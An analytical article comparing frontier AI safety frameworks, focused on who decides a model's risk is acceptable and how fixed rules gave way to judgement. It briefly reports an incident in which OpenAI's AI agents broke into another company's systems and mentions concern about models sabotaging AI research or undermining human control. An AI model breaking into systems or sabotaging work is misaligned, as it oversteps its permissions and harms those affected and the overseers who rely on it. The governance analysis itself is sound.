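# Do "acceptable risk" judgements in frontier AI safety frameworks constrain deployment?

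## What is an acceptable-risk determination?

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer publishes how it will identify, reduce and make decisions about severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote the first such policy and limited it to catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Most later frameworks cover a short list of dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

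An acceptable-risk determination is a developer's decision that the risk remaining after safeguards are in place is low enough, or justified enough, to proceed. The decision usually concerns external deployment, meaning release to customers or the public. Some developers also make it before internal deployment, when their own staff and systems start to use the model.

### Where the frameworks came from

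METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) credits METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, with introducing the idea in 2023. ARC Evals, as METR was then known, advised Anthropic on its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which took effect that September. Anthropic based the policy's structure on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials, with stricter security and testing for models with more dangerous abilities. The company would pause training or delay release if it became able to build stronger models before it could comply with those measures. Anthropic expected its nearest-term commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints".

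Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks of their own. According to the UK government, they would do so before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Under the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, each company was to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless it adequately mitigated them. It would continue developing or deploying a model only if it assessed that residual risk, the risk left after mitigation, would stay below those thresholds. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments were voluntary and left the assessment to the company. Outside evaluators and governments could contribute "as appropriate", but no one else had to agree with the result.

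In early 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, still listed seven companies that had promised to publish a framework but had not done so. By December 2025, METR counted twelve companies with a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Nine of them had written down conditions for halting a deployment. In the March 2025 edition of its comparison, METR described the purpose of the policies as keeping risk at an acceptable level, but added in a footnote that there was no consensus on what level is acceptable.

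### From a risk to a decision

Companies use different terms, but the order of the steps is much the same. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) describes these steps unusually explicitly and calls the last one a "risk acceptance determination". The risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon can illustrate these steps.

The developer first identifies the risk by building a threat model, which describes how harm could occur. It covers who the attacker is, what knowledge or equipment the attacker lacks, and which of those gaps an AI model could fill. A risk missed at this stage is unlikely to get a dedicated test later.

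**Testing against a capability threshold.** The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, which describes the level of dangerous ability that requires extra safeguards or review. Google DeepMind sets its threshold for this danger at the point where a model gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. The developer then tests the model against this threshold, for instance with question sets or with trials that compare people with and without access to the model.

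Tests take time and abilities grow during training, so developers try to leave a margin. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to give warning before a model reaches the level of real concern. Anthropic's 2023 policy was to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is roughly the computing power that a model of that ability would have needed without improvements in training methods. The company designed the tests to trigger early, with a target margin of a factor of six, so that a model could not easily become dangerous between two rounds of testing.

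If Google DeepMind finds that a model has reached none of the company's thresholds, it treats the risk as acceptable without further steps, reasoning that the model cannot contribute much to a severe harm. A finding of "below the threshold" is therefore an acceptable-risk determination as well as a test result.

**Applying mitigations.** If the model has crossed the threshold, the developer adds mitigations, or safeguards. Some target misuse, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring how it is used, and verifying users' identities. Others protect the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model, because someone who steals them can remove the refusal training and use the model without any monitoring.

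To estimate the residual risk, the developer tests the model with its safeguards on. Experts called red-teamers try to extract dangerous help from it, and the company measures how often they succeed. The results can be fairly precise, but the residual risk also depends on how many people will attempt an attack, how widely the company releases the model, and what help those people could already get elsewhere. Google DeepMind considers whether a competitor's public model has the same abilities and weaker safeguards. If so, the company regards its own release as less likely to add materially to the danger. The danger that a release adds is called the marginal risk. When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's critical thresholds, the company also writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is safe enough for its intended use.

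**Deciding whether to proceed.** Someone with authority compares the residual risk with the risk the company is willing to accept. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, the company's leadership approves or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Possible outcomes include a full release, a release to a small group, more work on the safeguards and no release. A developer may go through the chain several times for one model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review each time a model moves from research to internal use and from there to the public.

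The weak step in this chain is the one from capability to risk. A developer could in principle avoid it by stating a risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept, given as a probability and a severity of harm. Aviation regulators do this when they set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of AI developers, explains in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* why its field mostly has not. Aviation has empirical data and well-understood failure modes, while AI developers have little accident history to calculate from and their systems may fail in unprecedented ways. The Forum calls capability thresholds an effective compromise because a company can measure what a model can do more easily than it can estimate how much harm will follow.

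That is a reasonable argument for using capabilities as a trigger, but a company that could not estimate the risk well enough to set a threshold for it must still decide later, without a numerical threshold, whether the risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

### Fixed requirements and judgements

A fixed requirement is a safeguard or test result that the developer names in advance and without which its framework forbids it to proceed. A developer worried about biological weapons could write such a rule like this:

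> We will not release the model unless it answers fewer than 1 in 20 of the restricted questions in our biology test.

The same developer could instead leave the matter to an acceptable-risk determination:

> We will not release the model unless we judge that our safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

Anyone who has the test and the result can check whether a company followed the first rule. The second rule's standard is the company's own opinion, so an outsider who knows every test result still cannot say whether the company complied. The outsider can only ask whether that opinion was honest and well founded.

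The first sentence closely follows a real rule. METR records that xAI, the developer of the Grok models, made an answer rate of less than 1 in 20 on restricted biology and chemistry questions a condition of deployment. But a fixed number does not guarantee caution. For dishonesty, xAI set the limit at a rate of less than 1 in 2 on MASK, a published honesty test. A company can choose a number that its models will meet easily, or a test that misses the dangerous behaviour, while a careful committee with full discretion might reject a model that had passed every test. A fixed requirement does, however, take the choice away from people who already have a finished model and a launch date when the decision is made.

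Many provisions combine fixed terms with judgement. Anthropic's 2023 policy made expert red-teaming a condition of releasing a model at the policy's next danger level, and expected at least many dozens of hours of work on each topic. Those terms were fixed, but release also depended on the experts failing to obtain information that "significantly enables catastrophic misuse", and someone had to judge what was significant.

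### Where discretion enters

Most frameworks mix fixed requirements with judgement, so a single label for a whole framework explains little. It is more useful to look at the four places where the developer can choose.

The earliest judgement is whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The developer has to interpret the test results, and if it decides that the model has not crossed the threshold, the requirements tied to that threshold do not apply. Anthropic's 2023 policy already allowed for this kind of judgement. If a test gave a warning before the next level of security was ready, the company would pause training and examine whether the test had been "overly conservative". If it concluded that the test was too conservative and confirmed that the model was not close to the next level of danger, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. Such a provision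 is reasonable because early tests for a new danger will sometimes be wrong, but it leaves the decision to a company that benefits from finding the test too strict.

Google DeepMind keeps discretion over its safeguards. It recommends a security level for each critical threshold, but may proceed with a different level that it assesses as adequate, for example because competitors protect similar models no better. It also leaves open which specific mitigations it will use until a model reaches the threshold, explaining that nobody can always anticipate the right safeguards for models that do not exist yet.

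Finally, the developer decides whether the residual risk is "acceptable" or, in OpenAI's phrase, "sufficiently minimized". The developer has the most discretion at this step because neither phrase contains a quantity.

Finally, the developer can amend the framework. All twelve companies in METR's comparison have provisions for updating their policies. Anthropic's 2023 policy required the board of directors to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of the company's governing bodies. The company also had to publish a change before acting on it. This process makes amendment harder, but it is internal to the company. The power to amend also affects the other three points, because a company that cannot meet a fixed requirement may be able to replace it.

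Amendments can tighten or loosen a framework. The April 2026 revision of Google DeepMind's framework added a lower tier of thresholds and raised the recommended security for models open to dangerous misuse. A commentary on the revision, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged it an improvement overall but objected that the framework "still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability". Events can also force a revision. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising its framework after a new model, Astra, came near the company's critical threshold for cyberattack ability. Such a revision may add protections that nobody had thought of before, or it may weaken the requirements for the model that prompted it, and only a comparison of the old and new texts can settle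 which has happened.

### Constraint and accountability

A framework constrains a release if the developer would have acted differently without it. The constraint can be a cancellation, a delay, a release to fewer customers, or an extra safeguard that the company would not otherwise have built. A delay because the product is unfinished does not count, even if the company mentions safety when it announces the new date.

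Nobody can observe what a company would have done without its framework, so the evidence is always indirect. The most persuasive evidence would be a record that a company changed its plans and accepted a disadvantage in doing so, together with a framework provision that explains the change. Weaker evidence can understate or overstate the framework's effect. A release that goes out on time may look unconstrained, yet the developer may have spent the previous year on security it knew its framework would require. Conversely, OpenAI wrote in November 2026 that it was holding back models such as GPT‑6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. That statement doesn't show how much of the caution came from the written framework and how much from the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems.

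A developer is accountable for a determination if people outside the company can see the reasons for it, test them and impose a consequence when they are bad. This standard is more demanding than the one the companies accepted in Seoul. The accountability section of the Seoul commitments asked them to follow their own commitments, maintain internal governance and assign people and resources to the work. A separate section on transparency asked them to make information public, with an exception for some sensitive commercial details. METR finds accountability provisions in all twelve frameworks, but it counts intentions to set up internal or external oversight, so a company can qualify without giving any outsider the power to object.

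Constraint and accountability can occur separately. If a cautious executive cancels a release under the framework and no one outside the company learns why, the framework has constrained the company without making it accountable. Another company might be accountable to a regulator that has full access to its reasoning and can fine it, even though its framework has never changed a decision.

The Frontier Model Forum argues that thresholds set in advance help with accountability, and that without them decisions "may become more ad hoc". Fixed requirements make it easier for outsiders to check a decision, because they can compare the stated result with the rule. Discretion makes this harder but not impossible. Judges regularly exercise discretion, for example, but they publish their reasons and a higher court can overturn their decisions.

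## Who decides that a model's risk is acceptable, and by what test?

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic each leave the final decision on a dangerous model to people inside the company, but their tests differ. Google DeepMind requires the remaining risk to be at an "acceptable level". OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Anthropic asks whether the benefits of its models justify the risk. None of them sets a numerical threshold, so a lot depends on the rules about what the decision-makers may consider, who can overrule them, and what the company must publish.

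### Google DeepMind: an acceptable level of risk

Google DeepMind sorts dangerous abilities into two tiers. A Critical Capability Level is an ability that could lead to severe harm if the company added no mitigations. A Tracked Capability Level, the lower tier added in April 2026, is an ability that could lead to significant but not severe harm. The framework gives no figure for "severe" or "significant".

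A model that reaches either misuse tier must meet two conditions before the company releases it, one for the safeguards on its use and one for the security of its weights.

Google DeepMind has to assess that its safeguards on use have reduced the residual risk to an acceptable level. It may consider how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can do, and how frequent and severe similar misuse has been. These factors follow the words "such as", so it may consider others. A factor can also count in either direction. For example, the safeguards have to be stronger if the data suggest that many people will attempt misuse, and can be weaker if few will.

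The framework comes closest to defining "acceptable" in its test for adequate safeguards. Safeguards are adequate if they have reduced the increase in the likelihood of harm to "an acceptable level", which is circular. The glossary ties acceptable levels of residual risk to the capability levels, but those describe what a model could do without safeguards, so they can't determine how much risk may remain once safeguards are in place.

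Google DeepMind also changes its point of comparison between the two steps. To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, it compares the model's contribution to misuse with a world without generative AI. To decide whether the residual risk is acceptable, it may compare the model with other companies' models. A model could therefore cross the threshold because it helps an attacker far more than a textbook would, and Google DeepMind could still judge the risk acceptable because a rival's model already gives the same help.

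The condition on securing model weights looks more like a fixed requirement. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each critical threshold, using a scale from RAND, a research organisation that has studied the theft of model weights. For help with weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation, the company recommends "Security Level 2+", which is RAND's second level plus extra protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The company's examples include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock searches for intruders. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI development, and level 4 for one that could replace any Google team working on AI capabilities at roughly the same cost.

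An auditor could check much of this, but Google DeepMind can also meet the condition with a different security level that it assesses as adequate. It may even conclude that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. In that case, the weights would no longer need protection from theft, and a judgement about benefits and risks would replace the security requirement. The company presents its levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply, and expects them to be of limited use unless other developers adopt them.

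The tests differ slightly for models that could speed up AI research or undermine human control. The company considers the model's "propensities", meaning how it tends to behave, and does not list competitors' models as a factor. At the lower tier, it may accept the risk if it thinks the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. These tests also apply to some internal uses.

According to a note at the end of the risk acceptance section, proportionality is "central" to deciding whether a mitigation is sufficient. The company should consider the mitigation and its effects as a whole, in proportion to the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". In practice, a safeguard's drawbacks count against it. Google DeepMind applies the idea openly in its security recommendations. It thinks security above Level 2+ is probably not warranted for cyberattack ability,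 because defenders can automate too and higher security would slow innovation. For a model that could automate AI research, it recommends exceptional security even if that substantially slows innovation.

A principle like this is hard to avoid, since no company would accept an enormous cost to remove a trivial risk. But the framework doesn't specify how much weight to give cost and risk. The company that weighs them also pays for the safeguard and earns the revenue from the release, while other people would bear most of the harm from a successful attack.

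Google DeepMind's framework assigns the decision that a model's risk is acceptable to "the appropriate governance function", which it does not name. The framework's section on governance is a single paragraph that describes the company's internal structure as comprehensive and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. The paragraph does not specify whether the function is a committee or one executive, whether it includes the people responsible for the launch, or who could overrule it. The same function can approve a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, without the full capability assessment that normally comes before a first release.

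Google DeepMind's framework does not commit the company to publishing the decision or the safety case behind it. The company aims to share relevant information with governments if a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". This provision seems to exclude models whose risk the company has judged to be adequately mitigated, although outsiders would most want to see the reasoning in those cases.

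### OpenAI: risks "sufficiently minimized"

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical level.

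A High ability significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical ability creates a new kind of danger. In biology, an ability is High if the model would give meaningful help to someone with only basic training who wanted to create a known threat. It is Critical if the model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process of making one without human help. In cybersecurity, a Critical model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human guidance.

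OpenAI does not release a model with High capability until its safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm. A model with Critical capability also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release it.

The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, works from two documents. A Capabilities Report gives the test results. A Safeguards Report lists the ways severe harm could happen, the safeguard against each, the evidence that the safeguard works and the risk that remains. For each safeguard it selects, OpenAI also chooses a way to measure effectiveness and a threshold the safeguard should reach. The process can therefore include numerical criteria, but the framework doesn't state them in advance or expressly require the company to publish them.

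The group bases its view on four things:

- the model's level of ability
- the ways in which that ability could cause severe harm
- the safeguards and their effectiveness
- the risk that already exists because of other companies' models

Commercial value is not on the list, and neither are benefits to users. On paper this is a narrower test than Google DeepMind's.

OpenAI can argue that it has dealt with a possible route to misuse by making one or more of three claims: that users cannot get the dangerous help out of the model, that monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable harm, or that the people with access will not misuse it. So even if users can sometimes get past a model's refusals with clever prompts, the model might still pass if only vetted customers can use it. This flexibility is sensible, because refusal training that is too weak for the public may be good enough for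 a hundred known security researchers. It also means that no particular safeguard is essential, and OpenAI says its examples are not a definitive checklist.

OpenAI's security controls for High models are firmer. It commits to multi-factor authentication, strict limits on who can access the model, round-the-clock incident response staff, and regular audits by outside firms. These are fixed requirements, but they protect the company's systems and do little to define how much misuse of a released model is tolerable.

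OpenAI's advisers can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. OpenAI tells them to keep further demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the OpenAI post that introduced the framework's second version, states the question more plainly as whether the model is "safe enough to deploy".

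OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any residual risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group to renewable one-year terms. OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the group's participation, because the group has no power to "filibuster".

The four factors therefore bind the advisers more clearly than they bind the chief executive, who only has to be "informed by" their recommendation. The chief executive must still follow the rule that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk. If the advisers found that the safeguards did not, a chief executive who wanted to proceed within the framework would have to disagree with them about the risk, and could not simply argue that the product was worth it.

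The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board sits above the chief executive. It can review decisions and demand information, and the board may reverse a decision or order a different course. Google DeepMind's framework describes no comparable power to overrule. But OpenAI's committee does not have to approve a release beforehand, so the chief executive's decision stands unless the committee steps in.

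In November 2026 OpenAI described the process more loosely, writing that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 text, the group reviews every deployment the framework covers. OpenAI may have relaxed its practice, or the wording may be looser only because the newer account includes early research stages at which the framework never required a review.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group learns about a model's risk largely from reports that staff prepare for it. Those staff are the subject of a dispute over whether OpenAI has disbanded its preparedness team. The framework gives duties to the advisory group, the leader of the safety organisation and the chief executive, but does not commit OpenAI to keeping a separate preparedness team. The company could therefore disband the team without breaking the framework, provided that other people did its work.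 The quality of the decision would depend on whether those people had the same skill, and the same freedom to report bad news about a model that colleagues wanted to launch.

For major deployments, OpenAI commits to publishing the scope of its tests, the results in each tracked category and its reasons for the decision. For models beyond the High threshold, OpenAI also describes the safeguards. It may redact or summarise any of this to protect safety or intellectual property. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation.

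### The unfinished rewrite of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) said that the company's revised approach would cover training as well as deployment and would extend beyond the existing *Preparedness Framework*. A new edition of the framework does not appear to have come out. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* offered some initial guidelines and said that the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". It called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how hard it would be to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's November account describes safety cases as a process already in use but does not present a new edition. The April 2025 framework therefore seems to remain in force, accompanied by a growing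 set of blog posts.

OpenAI also has a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, with a section on "systemic risk acceptance determination". It covers harmful manipulation and loss of control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI (2026) introduced it in May as an explanation of how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation.

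The delay matters because the old 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model that is at the Critical level in any category until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is one of the most categorical rules in any of the frameworks. OpenAI also expected to update the document before any of its models reached that level.

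That plan became outdated. In August, when OpenAI thought that Astra might have Critical cyber ability, it paused many Astra workloads and let others run under its strictest security. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. The post has a section on the safeguards that critical capabilities require, so OpenAI could reasonably claim to have specified a standard by then.

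The 2025 text does not rule this out. In it, OpenAI did not promise to put the standard in the framework itself, to publish it a certain time in advance, or to have anyone outside the company approve it. The halt lasts until the company writes down what would be good enough. That can still be valuable, since it forces the company to stop and think about a danger it has not yet planned for. But it limits what the company may eventually do much less than the word "halt" suggests.

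### Anthropic: risks justified by benefits

Anthropic's test is the most explicit about weighing risks against benefits. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. In it, the company must analyse the risk that remains after mitigations for each way its models could cause a catastrophe. It then gives an overall assessment and a "risk-benefit determination", which explains whether and why it believes the benefits justify the risks.

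The 2023 policy covered catastrophes starting at thousands of deaths. The current one describes larger catastrophes, referring generally to the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems".

A company that applies this test can call a risk high and proceed anyway. Under the other two frameworks, a decision to proceed implies that the company considers the remaining risk low enough. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the danger from other companies' models. Readers may prefer this approach because a decision is easier to argue with when the company separates its estimate of the danger from its reasons for accepting it. But the test also permits more, since the policy sets no ceiling on risk and a large enough benefit could in principle justify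 almost any risk.

Anthropic's introduction to the policy refers to benefits "to the world", which seems to exclude the company's own profit. It does not explain how to measure these benefits or compare them with a small chance of a catastrophe. Some are fairly concrete, such as a model that finds software flaws before attackers do, but others are harder to check. When the company relies on a comparison with competitors, it also has to discuss how advancing its models benefits its mission and its ability to contribute to safety research and policy. A developer that believes the world is safer when it is at the frontier could find that benefit in nearly every release.

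The policy also contains firmer commitments. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will maintain or improve a set of protections it calls ASL-3. These include classifiers, programs that screen a model's conversations for dangerous content, which must be at least as robust as the first ones the company used for this purpose. Specific measures may change, but the overall protection may not get weaker, which gives outsiders something to compare over time.

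Anthropic accompanies each of its own plans with recommendations for the whole industry. For the chemical and biological danger just described, it says a developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing its models will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet that standard but does not guarantee it.

The gap is wider for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's recommendation for the industry would probably require security close to level 4 on RAND's scale. Its own plan is to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use, and to share policy recommendations on detecting such threats. It declines to commit to the industry standard unilaterally, for reasons related to competitors. Outsiders can therefore read what Anthropic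 thinks would be safe, but they cannot hold the company to it.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the Risk Report. They also make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the development and deployment plans that follow from it. They have to send their decision to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after they have made it. The policy does not expressly allow either body to reverse the decision, although a board ordinarily has authority over its chief executive.

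As an exception, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report if a comparison with the risk from other companies' models plays a "major role" in the decision to go ahead. This is stronger than OpenAI's arrangement, in which the board can step in but its approval is not required.

The policy does not specify who decides when the comparison is important enough to trigger this approval. It does make the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for "judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", so the decision seems to fall by default to one of the two people whose authority the exception would limit.

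A Risk Report covers Anthropic's models as they stood on a given date, and does not accompany each new release. If the company releases a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not expressly require a new risk-benefit determination at that point. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant deployment decisions on the basis of the company's risk assessments. However, the company might not publicly explain why the benefits justify the risk until months after the release.

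Anthropic publishes more of its reasoning than the other frameworks require. The public version of a Risk Report must cover the evidence, safeguards and conclusions. The company discloses each redaction and aims to explain it briefly. At least 200 employees receive the full text. In some circumstances, the company must also obtain an external review.

### Numerical rules at xAI, and Meta's first framework

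Under its February 2025 framework, Meta based its decisions on whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a catastrophic scenario. Meta would stop developing such a model if it could not mitigate the risk. If a model gave significant help but did not fully enable the scenario, Meta would hold it back until the risk was reduced to a moderate level. A leadership team made the decision after a review of the residual risk, and the framework set no numerical limit. Meta has since moved to a second version, so these terms may be out of date.

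xAI went furthest towards a number, with its limits on restricted answers and on dishonesty. Such limits describe the model's behaviour on a test, which is some distance from the risk to the public. They take no account of how many people will try to misuse the model or of how useful a forbidden answer would be to them. Repetition also changes the picture. Suppose that a model sits exactly at xAI's limit for biology and chemistry, and that each dangerous request has an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer. The chance that someone who makes 20 requests gets at least one answer is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In reality, attempts are not independent and a company may ban the user long before the twentieth. The calculation still shows that a low answer rate and a low risk are different things.

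### One set of safeguards, two levels of risk

An invented example shows how much room these tests leave. Suppose that a developer's safeguards stop 99% of serious attempts to misuse a model. Of the attempts that get through, 1% succeed and cause severe harm, because most attackers fail for other reasons. The expected number of harmful events in a year is then:

> number of attempts × 0.01 × 0.01

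If people make 1,000 serious attempts a year, the expected number of events is 0.1 a year, or one every ten years on average. If they make 10 attempts a year, it is 0.001, or one every thousand years. The risk differs by a factor of a hundred even though the model and its safeguards are the same.

At 1,000 attempts, Google DeepMind could reject the release because attempted misuse is frequent, or approve it because the safeguards stop nearly every attempt and a rival's public model has weaker safeguards. At 10 attempts, it could approve the release because misuse is rare, or reject it because even one event would be severe and the safeguards still let 1 attempt in 100 through.

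OpenAI's advisers would have the same freedom. If they chose 99% as the threshold for an effective safeguard, the model would pass that part of the review however many attackers there were. They would still have to judge whether the remaining risk was "sufficiently" small, and the framework does not specify whether 0.1 is small enough or 0.001 is too much.

At Anthropic, whether a risk is acceptable would depend on the benefits. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer might accept 0.1 events a year for a model they expected to speed up medical research, but refuse 0.001 a year if the event could kill a large part of humanity. Either decision would comply with the policy as long as they followed the procedure and explained their reasoning.

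A limit like xAI's would remove the discretion. If the developer counted each attempt that got through as an answered question, the model's rate would be 1 in 100, well below the limit of 1 in 20. The model would pass in both cases, even though the risk differs a hundredfold between them.

Now suppose the developer had stated a risk tolerance of 0.01 severe events a year. That tolerance would rule out the release at 1,000 attempts and allow it at 10. The engineers would also have a target, since at 1,000 attempts the safeguards would have to stop 99.9% of them to bring the expected number of severe events down to 0.01.

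Even with a stated tolerance, the developer would keep some discretion, because it would have to estimate the inputs. If it estimated 100 attempts instead of 1,000, the original safeguards would just meet the limit, and there may be little evidence to show which estimate is right. But people would then be arguing about how many people will try to misuse the model, rather than about the word "acceptable", and outsiders can bring their own evidence on the number of attempts.

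### The three main frameworks compared

| | Google DeepMind, version 3.1 (April 2026) | OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Test for proceeding** | Residual risk is at an "acceptable level" | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Benefits justify the risks |
| **Stated risk tolerance** | None | None | None |
| **Main factors** | Safeguards, scale of release, other public models, past misuse; cost to innovation through proportionality | Ability, routes to harm, safeguards, risk from other companies' models | Risk after mitigations, benefits to the world; competitors' models in some cases |
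| **Firmest requirement** | Recommended security levels, with alternatives | Security controls for High models; a halt at Critical until the company specifies a standard | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 for chemical and biological risks |
| **Who decides** | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" | The chief executive or a designate, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
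| **Who can overrule or block** | Not stated | The board may reverse a decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if comparison with competitors plays a major role |
| **What the company must publish** | No public report; aims to inform governments of unmitigated, material risks | Test results and reasons for major deployments; safeguards for models beyond High | A redacted Risk Report every three to six months; a separate analysis for significantly more capable models |

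## Why did fixed requirements give way to judgement?

Anthropic and OpenAI started in 2023 with firmer rules than they have today. Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. OpenAI promised to release only models whose remaining risk it scored as "medium" or lower. Both have since moved towards judgements about risk. Google DeepMind never made a comparable promise, and its revisions mainly spelled out judgements it had always reserved the right to make.

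Developers argue that nobody can specify safeguards for abilities that do not exist yet, that tests are too immature to support strict rules, and that a company that pauses alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. Critics answer that people relied on the earlier promises, and that a rule does not bind a company that can change it as soon as it becomes burdensome. Most of this debate concerns Anthropic, which had made the strictest promise.

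### Anthropic's policy before 2026

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic called each set of required safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). In the post introducing version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) explained that it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in considerable detail. It had deliberately left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined because it did not yet know what much stronger models would require.

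Anthropic hoped the levels would push its own staff to build safeguards in time and encourage other developers to adopt similar policies. It also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would give governments and competitors a clear reason to act. Some of the later safeguards, such as protection against misuse by states, would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone, and Anthropic was counting on governments to be involved by the time those were needed.

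In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy removed much of the detail, for reasons given in the changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance, because fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warranted, and instead required itself to make a positive case that a model was far enough below each threshold. It dropped the sixfold safety margin because it did not think the science could support such a precise figure. It also replaced specific ASL-3 safeguards with descriptions of what the safeguards should achieve. Some changes made the policy more demanding, such as a new threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

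In March 2025, version 2.1 of Anthropic's policy dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time the company had developed models at the current level. Anthropic considered the commitment needlessly complex because dangerous abilities do not emerge in neat groups. It promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

Anthropic retained its promise to stop in all these versions. Under version 2.2, if it could not meet the ASL-3 standard at once, it could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those were not possible either, it would replace the released model with a weaker one or, where the problem was security, delete the model's weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. The company expected to rarely need to withdraw a model or delete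 its weights.

### A narrower security standard in May 2025

ASL-3 security has to protect a model's weights from most thieves, including some of the company's own employees. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) required controls against most insider risk and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, version 2.2 excluded all "sophisticated" insiders. It defined them by their access rather than their skill, as anyone who had standing access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. After this change, the standard had to stop only employees without such access.

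Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards.

Anthropic argued that the excluded protection would have made little difference. For biological and similar weapons, it worried about many people using a model without safeguards. It thought this was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, than from theft. It added that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing the model. For models that automate AI research, its main concern was sabotage by the models themselves.

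The argument about numbers is incomplete, because having few potential thieves makes a theft less likely but does not limit the harm from one. A single employee who stole the weights and published them would give everyone a copy without safeguards, and Anthropic could not fix that afterwards as it can fix a jailbreak.

Anthropic changed the requirement before the launch, which looks bad but does not prove that it would have failed the older standard. While preparing for ASL-3, the company may have noticed that the standard required protections it considered pointless, or it may have found that it could not have them ready in time. Because the、change came first, outsiders never learned whether Anthropic could have met the old requirement. They can debate the question only because Anthropic published the change and its reasons.

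### The end of the unilateral pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, introduced the split between the company's own plans and its recommendations for the whole industry.

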